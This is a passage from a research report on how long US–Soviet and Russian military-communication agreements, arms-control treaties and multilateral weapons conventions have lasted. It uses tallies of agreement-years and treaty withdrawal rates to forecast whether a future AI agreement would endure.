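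A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against the delay. If the United States skipped the meeting, the Soviets could claim that it had broken the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. Violations were also a poor reason to cancel the review, since it was the place to seek redress for them. The Pentagon refused to allow the delay, and the delegation went to Moscow as planned. It showed its displeasure by turning down the more lavish social events outside the capital. The Soviet officers were somewhat hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

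This near miss shows the agreement's strength better than a list of meetings does. The agreement survived that spring partly because an official made a good argument at the right moment. With a different adviser, the 1980 review might well have been late. The reviews of 1981 to 1983 went ahead in what Winkler calls the "saltines and seltzer" format. In 1981 the Soviet visitors toured the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia, and in 1982 the American delegation had orders not to spend a night outside Moscow.

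On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island. The Soviet navy then harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested in the way the agreement prescribed, and Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, according to Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, the Soviet delegation discussed its conduct openly and worked hard to preserve the agreement. Although both accounts come from American officers who had run the arrangement, they describe its complaint procedure working as intended after a serious violation.

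The exception was in 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that year's review from May to November because a Soviet sentry had killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, in East Germany. By the U.S. Naval Institute's account, the reviews otherwise continued through years when the two countries suspended all their other military contacts.

On 12 February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships were inside Soviet territorial waters, claiming the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross a country's coastal waters peacefully. The Incidents at Sea agreement covered the high seas, so it could not settle what foreign warships were allowed to do closer to shore. The two governments settled that question in a separate statement in 1989.

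### Incidents at Sea since 2014

After Russia seized Crimea in March 2014, the Pentagon suspended military exercises, bilateral meetings and port visits with Russia. The Incidents at Sea agreement stayed in force, but it is unclear from public announcements of later reviews whether the 2014 review meeting took place. If it did not, that would be the second interruption to the reviews.

The record of meetings is clearer from 2016. That spring, soon after Russian aircraft flew very close to a US destroyer, a Russian fighter rolled over the top of an American reconnaissance plane. Delegations from the two countries met in Moscow on 8 June, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. They met again in Newport, Rhode Island, on 25 July 2017, according to EU Reporter's *INCSEA prevention of incidents on and over the high seas* (2017), and in Moscow on 25 July 2018. The U.S.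 Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) also records meetings in Washington on 18 July 2019 and in Moscow on 25 May 2021. The navies skipped 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so that gap does not count as an interruption.

The May 2021 review appears to be the last that either government has announced. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months later. The two delegations had celebrated the agreement's fortieth anniversary together in Washington in 2012, but Winkler saw no prospect of a similar celebration for the fiftieth in May 2022. He argued that the agreement was still worth keeping because its negotiators had designed it for such periods of tension.

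Five annual reviews were due between 2022 and 2026. If none took place, the gap is far longer than the 1985 interruption. The two sides may have met without announcing it, since confidentiality was always part of the arrangement. But the US Navy announced the reviews of the late 2010s, when relations were already poor, so its silence since then probably means the meetings have stopped.

In December 2023, the U.S. Naval Institute described the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement as still in place with Russia. On 14 March that year, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea, then struck and destroyed it. Shugart (2024), a former US submarine officer, writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that these manoeuvres would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The 1972 rules protected people in ships and aircraft, but by 2023 machines did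 much of the surveillance. An agreement can therefore remain in force for half a century and no longer cover much of the activity it was meant to regulate. The navies might have agreed to add drones at the annual review, but it was probably no longer being held.

### Agreements that ask for very little

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War is the clearest case of an agreement that is easy to keep because nobody enforces it. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1973. In the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974), each side promises not to threaten or use force against the other, its allies or third countries where this could endanger international peace. If a risk of nuclear war appears, the two must begin "urgent consultations" at once. The agreement creates no office and schedules no meetings. It has unlimited duration and no withdrawal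 clause.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Russian invasion of Ukraine are hard to reconcile with a promise not to use force against other countries. The United States also fought wars in those decades that others might judge by the same clause. Neither government ended the agreement over any of these wars. The agreement has added more than 53 agreement-years to the record, but they are little evidence of whether rivals keep promises that demand much of them, because a government can break this one without failing an inspection or missing a meeting.

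The more specific Accidents Measures agreement of 1971 requires each side to tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised event that could set off one of its nuclear weapons, and about unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of war. Each side must also announce planned launches of missiles that will travel beyond its own territory towards the other. Urgent messages go through the hotline. The duty to report accidents applies only after something has gone badly wrong, so both governments hope for long periods without a message. Outsiders cannot tell whether a government had no accidents in such a period or had one and kept quiet.

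### Agreements that run on routine messages

The later agreements required more of the two militaries. Under the 1987 agreement, each country set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its capital, staffed day and night, to exchange standard messages about missiles and exercises. The 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The 1989 agreement on exercises requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year. Both kinds of notice go through the centres.

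The centres also carried notices under New START, the 2010 treaty that capped long-range nuclear weapons. Article VII, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), made them the normal channel for reporting changes in each side's arsenal. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped reporting where its missiles were, but its foreign ministry said it would go on exchanging launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The United States cut back its own reporting under New START that June and also stopped giving missile locations, but the State Department said it would continue to send notices of launches and major exercises.

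New START has since expired, and no bilateral treaty now limits nuclear weapons, as Masters and Baumgartner note in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*. The centres lost much of their work as a result, but they still transmit launch and exercise notices, and their own agreement does not depend on the treaty.

The Agreement on Dangerous Military Activities extended the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement to all the armed forces. The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) covers four kinds of behaviour: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering forces in agreed "Special Caution Areas", and interfering with command networks. Its annexes give radio frequencies and phrases for pilots and ground units, while ships use the special signals developed under the 1972 agreement.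 Either side may propose a caution area, the other may decline, and each may later cancel one it has accepted.

This agreement also provides for a Joint Military Commission that meets at least once a year. Its meetings are much less well documented in public sources than the naval reviews, so the lack of a known interruption is weak evidence that the commission has kept meeting.

### The centre that never opened

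In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would have shared data from their missile warning systems around the clock. If one country's satellites had picked up an ambiguous launch, the officers could have compared it with the other country's data. Five years earlier, Russian operators had briefly mistaken a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile attack, so both governments understood why such a center would be useful.

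The centre never opened. The two sides argued about taxes on American equipment and about who would be liable if something went wrong during construction, and relations worsened before they had resolved these issues. These practical problems arose because the agreement required a building, foreign staff and shared equipment, while the hotline had required only a terminal at each end.

A related memorandum of December 2000, on notices before and after missile launches, was meant to work through the same centre and never came into use either. It isn't on the fixed list. Including it would raise the share of agreements that never operated from one in nine to two in ten, but it would add little independent evidence, because the second failure followed from the first.

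### The tally

In the order in which the table lists them, the eight agreements that operated contribute

$$63.5+55.2+54.5+53.5+39.2+38.5+36.9+36.9 = 378.2$$

agreement-years.

| Outcome | Count |
|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 9 |
| Brought into operation | 8 |
| Agreement-years in force | 378 |
| Ended | 0 |
| Interrupted | At least 1 |
| Never operated | 1 |

None of the eight agreements has ended in a combined 378 years. That is a strong record, but the agreements are not independent trials, and all those years fall within the same 63 calendar years. Some agreements also depend on others, since accident warnings use the hotline, and launch and exercise notices use the risk reduction centres. Closing the centres could therefore have damaged three agreements at once. The hotline, Accidents Measures and Prevention of Nuclear War agreements, which have no exit clause, account for 172 of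 the 378 years, or about 46%.

The list also leaves out newer arrangements, and including them could add to the interruptions in the record. For example, in 2015 the United States and Russia signed a memorandum to keep their aircraft apart over Syria, backed by a telephone line between their militaries. Russia announced in April 2017 that it was suspending the memorandum, after American missiles struck a Syrian air base, and restored it within weeks.

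The figure for interruptions is the least certain in the table. Only Incidents at Sea has a public meeting record detailed enough to check, and it has one confirmed interruption (1985), an unresolved question about 2014, and a probable gap since 2022. For the other seven agreements, "none" in the first table means that no refusal is publicly known. Forecasters can use the zero for endings with some confidence, but the single confirmed interruption doesn't show that missed meetings are rare.

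## Did US–Soviet agreements that limited weapons last as long?

Agreements that limited weapons did not last as long. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed eleven main agreements that capped, banned or destroyed weapons or weapons material. Two never came into force, six have ended, and a newer treaty replaced one. The two still in force both limit nuclear explosions. Neither government has formally left any of their eight working narrow agreements. Both groups of agreements had only two parties, so that can't be what made the narrow ones last.

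### Eleven agreements on a fixed list

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) and an overview by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and SORT for Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty.

| Agreement | What it limited | In force | Ended | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
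| ABM Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | 3 October 1972 | 13 June 2002 | US withdrawal |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Missile launchers | 3 October 1972 | 3 October 1977 | Expired without replacement |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | 1990 | – | Still in force |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Other nuclear explosions above 150 kilotons | 1990 | – | Still in force |
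| SALT II | Missile launchers and bombers | Never (signed 1979) | – | Never in force |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019 | US withdrawal |
| START I | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 | Expired 14 months before its replacement |
| START II | The same, at lower levels | Never (signed 1993) | – | Never in force |
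| SORT | Long-range warheads | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011 | Superseded by New START |
| Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement | Surplus plutonium | July 2011 (disputed) | October 2025 | Russian withdrawal |
| New START | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 | Expired without replacement |

Some of these classifications are debatable. SALT I expired while the two governments were still negotiating SALT II. They agreed to keep observing it in the meantime, but it counts as ended because no replacement was in force. START I also counts as ended because it expired while negotiators in Geneva were still working on New START, although one could fairly call New START a late renewal.

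The plutonium agreement is the hardest to classify. Each side promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium* dates its entry into force to July 2011. Russia suspended it in October 2016, under a law that set preconditions for resuming (RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Law Suspending U.S.-Russian Plutonium Agreement*), and Vladimir Putin signed the law on withdrawal in October 2025. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, argues that the agreement was never in force, because Russia never officially published its 2011 ratification law (IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025)). Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally can't use its domestic law to escape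 a treaty, and the Russian parliament evidently considered the agreement in force when it denounced it. The agreement therefore counts here as in force from 2011 and ended by withdrawal.

The Congressional Research Service names two bilateral limits that are not on the list. A 1990 agreement to destroy chemical weapons never came into force, and a 1993 deal under which the United States bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads ran to completion. Including them would not change the number of endings.

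The two agreements still in force require little of either government. They ban nuclear explosions above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Washington and Moscow signed them in 1974 and 1976 but brought them into force only in 1990. For most of the time since, both have kept to moratoriums on nuclear tests of any size, though the State Department has raised concerns about Russia's compliance. A government that has stopped testing gives up nothing by accepting a limit on the size of its tests.

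### ABM: one side wanted what the treaty forbade

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles each, reduced to one site in 1974. The two governments reasoned that if neither could shoot down the other's missiles, neither would need to build more missiles to get through. At first the United States gave up little under the treaty. It completed its one permitted site, in North Dakota, and soon closed it because it was not worth the money.

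Ronald Reagan wanted far larger missile defences than the treaty allowed. In 1983 he began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against an all-out Soviet attack, and in 1985 his negotiators proposed replacing the treaty with one that permitted larger defences. The talks failed, but the United States stayed in the treaty, probably in part because it had no shield ready to deploy.

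The pressure returned in August 1998, when North Korea tested a three-stage missile. Bill Clinton planned a limited national defence but postponed construction after disappointing tests. In 2001 George W. Bush asked Russia to join him in setting the treaty aside. Russia offered to amend it so that the United States could test more freely, but reportedly wanted a say in which tests complied, and Bush refused. He gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Within days, builders broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty had banned, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Bush did not base the withdrawal on any Russian violation, but on wanting defences against other countries that the treaty did not allow.

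The next day, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II. The Russian parliament had approved START II only on condition that the United States ratify several amendments to the ABM Treaty, which Clinton never sent to the Senate because he expected it to reject them. Russia's announcement was largely symbolic, as the Arms Control Association noted, since START II had never come into force. But the episode shows that problems with one arms limit could keep another from taking effect.

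### INF: an alleged violation, and China outside the treaty

Within three years, the two sides had done most of what the INF Treaty required, destroying 2,692 missiles by 1991. The ban on building more had no end date, but inspections stopped in May 2001, so neither side could send inspectors when suspicions arose later.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After American officials identified it as the 9M729, Russia denied testing it to that range and charged that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's dispute commission met in 2016 and 2017 but resolved neither complaint. American officials said Russia had begun deploying the missile by then. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave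 the treaty, his administration gave formal notice in early February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

The alleged Russian violation probably explains only part of the US withdrawal, because Washington had complained of it for almost five years before leaving. Trump also cited China's missiles. China was not a party to the treaty, so it could build the weapons that the United States and Russia could not, and even perfect Russian compliance would not have changed that. Russia had said in 2007 that it might withdraw, and some outside analysts thought it was reacting partly to the missiles of China and other neighbours.

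### New START: the inspections stopped first

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, Joe Biden and Putin extended it by five years. The treaty allowed no further extension, so keeping the limits legally binding after February 2026 would have required a new agreement.

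Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he made resumption conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine, and wanted future arms talks to include France and the United Kingdom. Later State Department reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. These findings are less certain than earlier ones because American officials had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors or Russia's usual data. Still, Russia appears to have largely obeyed the cap for three years after refusing inspections.

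In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had sent no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. American officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. The ABM, INF and New START cases therefore all involved a country outside the treaty, North Korea in the ABM case and China in the INF and New START cases.

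### What has replaced New START

No binding agreement has replaced New START. On the day it expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty." His officials want it to include China, which refuses. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators also discussed a six-month informal understanding, according to the news site Axios, but American officials did not confirm it. The only concrete result was a narrow agreement to reopen a high-level dialogue between the two countries' militaries, suspended since 2021 (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)).

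The Kremlin said in February that both sides saw a need to start arms talks quickly. Six months later a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries have had a formal nuclear dialogue with France and the United Kingdom since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. In December there were still no negotiations on a new limit.

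By the dates in the table, no treaty cap on long-range nuclear weapons was legally in force between October 1977, when SALT I expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect. The Federation of American Scientists is therefore not quite right to describe the current period as the first since 1972 without one. For about half of that earlier gap, the two governments voluntarily observed SALT I and then SALT II, until Reagan announced in May 1986 that he would no longer be guided by SALT II. Informal restraint can therefore last for years, and Lavrov's moratorium might too. But unlike in 2026, the two governments were negotiating a replacement treaty in the late 1970s.

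### The tally

In the order in which the table lists them, the nine agreements that came into force contribute

$$29.7+5.0+36.0+36.0+31.2+15.0+7.7+14.3+15.0 = 189.9$$

agreement-years.

| Outcome | Narrow agreements | Arms limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 9 | 11 |
| Brought into operation | 8 | 9 |
| Agreement-years in force | 378 | 190 |
| Ended | 0 | 6 |
| Completed or superseded | 0 | 1 |
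| Interrupted | At least 1 | At least 2 |
| Never operated | 1 | 2 |
| In force five years after signature | 8 | 6 |
| In force on 4 December 2026 | 8 | 2 |

The interruptions are Russia's suspensions of the plutonium agreement and New START. The count at five years matters because the same criterion applies to the question about a future AI cap. The two treaties limiting nuclear tests don't meet it because they took 16 and 14 years to come into force.

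The arms limits ended at a rate of one for every 32 agreement-years. All eight narrow agreements are still in force, but at that rate we would expect only about two to be. A more lenient count would treat SALT I and START I as continued and the plutonium agreement as never in force. That leaves three endings in about 176 agreement-years, and at that rate we would expect three or four of the narrow agreements to have survived.

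Part of the gap comes from how the governments drafted the agreements. Three of the six agreements that ended did so because their terms ran out, and none of the narrow agreements needs both sides to renew it to stay in force. But the other three ended through withdrawal, which drafting does not explain. Governments probably put end dates on weapons limits because they did not want to be bound indefinitely, so the end dates may partly reflect the same reluctance that led to the withdrawals.

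Comparing agreements that limited weapons with those that didn't during the same dispute gives better evidence than the totals, because the two governments and the state of their relations are the same for both. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to stop considering SALT II, but American naval officers still went to Moscow for the 1980 Incidents at Sea review. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles, but the 1984 naval review went ahead. In 2023 Russia suspended New START but kept sending notices of missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

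### What a list of famous successes leaves out

The US and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on May 25, 1972, and the ABM Treaty and SALT I the next day, during Richard Nixon's summit in Moscow. Only Incidents at Sea is still in force. Of the 20 agreements on the full list, six ended and three never operated. A forecaster who counted only the hotline and Incidents at Sea, which have lasted a combined 118 years without either ending, could easily conclude that rivals keep their two-party agreements.

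Leaving out the caps is reasonable when the new agreement is a communication channel, but the remaining record is no evidence that a two-party cap would last. Pooling all 20 agreements would be a mistake, because the average would overstate the risk to a channel and understate the risk to a cap.

Even the division between caps and channels may be too simple, because what a party gives up by staying in an agreement may matter more than whether the text contains a cap. The test limits have survived for 36 years, but they cap something neither government has much wanted to do. The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years, and for much of that time the United States had no national defence ready to build. Forecasters would struggle to use this explanation, since what a party gives up is much easier to judge after someone has left. In 1983, for example, Reagan wanted to defend the whole country against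 missiles, yet the treaty that forbade it outlasted his presidency by 13 years.

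## How often do states leave broad conventions?

States rarely leave broad conventions. By the strictest count available, fewer than 1% of multilateral treaty ratifications between 1945 and 2010 ended in unilateral withdrawal. The United States and China both belong to the five weapons conventions closest in subject to a deal on a dangerous technology, and neither has left any of them. But both stayed out of several other bans, and in January 2026 the United States announced more exits from international bodies at once than ever before.

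### Why two large counts differ

The larger count, from Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, uses the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register in which UN members have to deposit their treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, states made 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties and filed 1,430 withdrawals. Schmidt classed 572 of the withdrawals, equal to 0.8% of ratifications, as unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound.

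The other 858 withdrawals were cooperative. The members of the Warsaw Pact, for example, dissolved it together in 1991. Governments left the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as they entered the World Trade Organization, and a state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves nine older agreements. Schmidt excludes these cases, which matches this report's rule that a superseded agreement has not ended.

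Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals against 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or 4.8%. That is six times Schmidt's share for nearly the same period. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of exit. Helfer includes withdrawals that accompany the ratification of a revised treaty, and "housekeeping" exits in which a foreign ministry clears out agreements that no longer matter. His total is close to the 1,430 that Schmidt counted before removing the cooperative cases.

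Most of the rest of the gap comes from the denominators. Schmidt counts every recorded act by which a state became bound, including accepting amendments to treaties it may already have joined. This probably helps explain why he has more than twice as many ratifications as Helfer. The datasets also differ because Helfer added records from the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other bodies, and left out treaties with no exit clause and withdrawal notices that states revoked before they took effect.

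| Count | Period | Exits | Ratifications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, unilateral exits | 1945–2010 | 572 | 74,255 | 0.8% |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 1945–2010 | 1,430 | 74,255 | 1.9% |
| Helfer, all withdrawals | 1945–2004 | 1,547 | 32,021 | 4.8% |

In Schmidt's data, 40% of exits were unilateral. If the same share applied to the exits Helfer counted, unilateral exits would equal about 1.9% of the ratifications he counted. A reasonable range for unilateral exits is therefore 0.8% to 1.9% of ratifications.

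These shares would work out to roughly 0.04% to 0.1% a year if the average ratification had been in place for 20 years (an assumption for illustration). Older treaties are more likely to have lost a party. Of the 265 multilateral treaties concluded in 1945–1949, 14% had lost at least one party by the end of 2004, compared with 3.5% of all those concluded since 1945. Helfer suggests that states may be discarding outdated agreements, but the older treaties have also had more time to lose parties.

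### Exits by subject, and exits that no register records

Schmidt's data also include the number of treaties in each field that had at least one unilateral exit. Some treaties belong to more than one field, and some belong to none.

| Subject | Treaties | With a unilateral exit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 244 | 9 | 3.7% |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 8.6% |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 11.5% |
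| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19.4% |
| All | 2,579 | 222 | 8.6% |

Security treaties have the best record, but nine cases is a small sample, and treaties with few members have fewer states that could leave. The figure may also be low because a government that secretly builds a banned weapon has no reason to file a notice of withdrawal. Schmidt points out that his data don't count states that stop complying without filing one.

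Only 2 of the 222 recorded first exits broke the treaty's own rules on leaving. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave none when it left the International Rice Commission, which requires six months. So few violations suggest that the register mostly records exits by states that follow the rules even when they leave.

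Whether a treaty has an exit clause also affects how many withdrawals appear in the register. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) recounts that the UN Secretary-General rejected the attempt because North Korea needed the consent of every other party. A state without that consent can stay on the list of members for decades after it tried to leave. The three US–Soviet agreements without exit clauses might look durable partly for the same reason.

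After a state leaves a convention, the remaining members also join fewer agreements with it. Schmidt compared states that belonged to a treaty with similar states outside it, before and after a member left. In the following seven years, members joined 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state than non-members did. For a treaty of average size, with about 25 members, that means 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. If the United States ended a two-party agreement with China, only China would have a grievance over the withdrawal.

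Neither author offers a comparable rate for bilateral treaties. Schmidt left them out partly because the register usually does not show which side ended a treaty. Helfer reports far more exits from bilateral treaties than from multilateral ones, but considers the bilateral data less reliable. Without the number of bilateral treaties in force, the comparison doesn't show that states are more likely to leave them.

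### Leaving international organisations

Joining a convention often means joining a body with a staff and a budget, such as the one that inspects chemical plants. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses a separate dataset of 534 formal organisations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and a permanent secretariat. It reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Withdrawals have not become more frequent in recent years. About half of the states that left later returned, and by some calculations governments did not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave.

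An article by the same authors on the politics site Good Authority adds that states withdrew from at least one organisation in 2% of country-years. Most states belong to dozens of organisations, so the chance that a state leaves a particular one in a given year must be far below 2%.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that states mostly leave international organisations, or threaten to, to bargain for changes. Governments whose preferences have moved away from those of other members are more likely to leave, as are countries losing power, which expect to have less leverage later. A rising country has a reason to wait, so on this theory China would be less likely than the United States to leave a shared institution, which fits recent events. Populist governments complain more about international organisations, but Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link between populism and leaving.

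Most withdrawals are isolated, but some come in clusters, which matters for any forecast that treats each year as independent. The peaks came at times of conflict between major powers. Germany's allies and others left the League of Nations and related bodies in 1935–1940, and the Soviet Union and its allies left several UN agencies in 1949–1952, though many of the communist states soon returned. A powerful state can also start a run of departures. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other countries had followed by 2017.

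### The record of the United States

The average across 198 countries is a poor guide to American behaviour. By Good Authority's count, the United States has withdrawn from 18 formal organisations, while the 387 withdrawals in the dataset average about two per country. Part of the difference is that the United States had more chances to withdraw, because it existed for the whole period and joined more organisations than most countries.

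A broader count, in Heinkelmann-Wild's *After Exit* (2021), is much higher. It lists 115 American withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020, 50 from organisations and 65 from agreements. These include what he calls soft exits, in which the United States signed an agreement but did not ratify it, or stayed in an organisation but cut off all its funding. Examples are the Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban in 1999 and Barack Obama's halt to UNESCO's funding in 2011. The total therefore should not be added to counts of formal withdrawals. The study also does not divide the total by the number of commitments the United States had made, so it does not give a rate of withdrawal.

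Heinkelmann-Wild judged that 80% of the organisations and 55% of the agreements held up after the United States withdrew, meaning that membership, support and meetings stayed level or grew. They were less likely to hold up when they could achieve little without the United States, or when Washington worked against them from outside. A convention on AI that lost the United States or China would presumably be in that position.

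The latest American exits are too recent to appear in either dataset. On 7 January 2026, Donald Trump ordered the government to leave 66 bodies and treaties, including the 1992 UN climate convention. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) reports that the United States would be the first country to leave that convention.

| Body or treaty | US exit announced | Position on 4 December 2026 |
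|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | January 2025 | Left on 22 January 2026 |
| Paris Agreement on climate | January 2025 | Left on 27 January 2026, for the second time |
| UNESCO | July 2025 | Still a member; exit due on 31 December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | January 2026 | Still a party; exit possible from January 2027 |
| GRECO, a European anti-corruption body | September 2026 | Reported as having left |

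The last entry comes from ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Trump withdraws U.S. from 66 international organizations and treaties* (2026) describes the withdrawal from the climate convention as done, but the convention requires a year's notice, so an announced withdrawal may not yet have legal effect. Freedman and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether a president may leave a treaty that the Senate approved. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without a Senate vote, so recent practice favours the president.

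The figure of 66 overstates the change, because only six of the bodies are formal intergovernmental organisations, according to Good Authority. Some of the others, such as the UN University, have no member states, so there is no membership to give up. Even so, leaving six would be a record, since the United States had never left more than two formal organisations in one year. By November, Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected people to judge the year's UN climate conference mainly by who took over the role the United States had given up.

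American exits and returns have often followed a change of president. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 under Trump, rejoined in 2021 under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. It has left UNESCO twice and come back twice. The five-year question about the AI incident channel runs to September 2031, so it includes the inauguration of a new president in January 2029.

None of the weapons conventions discussed next is on the list of 66.

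### Five weapons conventions

| Convention | US joined | Soviet Union or Russia joined | China joined | States that left | Notice required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 1967 | 1983 | None | One year |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 1970 | 1992 | North Korea, 2003 | Three months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 1975 | 1984 | None | Three months |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1995 | 1982 | 1982 | None | One year |
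| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 | None | 90 days |

All three major powers joined all five conventions, and none has left. Each convention lets a party leave with a year's notice or less, so legal barriers can't explain why they stayed.

Some conventions restrict their members much more than others. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither the United States nor the Soviet Union much wanted to put them in 1967. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons, but a state can join by accepting any two of its protocols and may decline the rest.

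The Non-Proliferation Treaty caps only the states without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence that a major power will accept a cap. North Korea, which had to give up something it wanted, gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The other parties have never formally settled its status, and the usual count of 191 members still includes it.

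The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest of the five cases. It bans a whole class of weapons for every member, and its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites. The United States had to destroy a stockpile of nearly 28,000 tonnes, which took until July 2023. The work was expensive, but successive presidents of both parties funded it and none tried to leave the convention. However, chemical weapons had become less useful to a country with modern conventional forces and nuclear weapons, so the United States was not giving up anything especially valuable.

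Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop every party from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021, but Syria remained a party. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, less than six months after Russia declared that it had destroyed its stockpile. Russia denied responsibility and also remained a party.

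### The Soviet Union stayed in and cheated

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a state breaking a convention while remaining a member. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and was one of the three governments that kept its official records. In the early 1970s, while the convention was gathering ratifications, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian biotechnology institutes that worked on weapons. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

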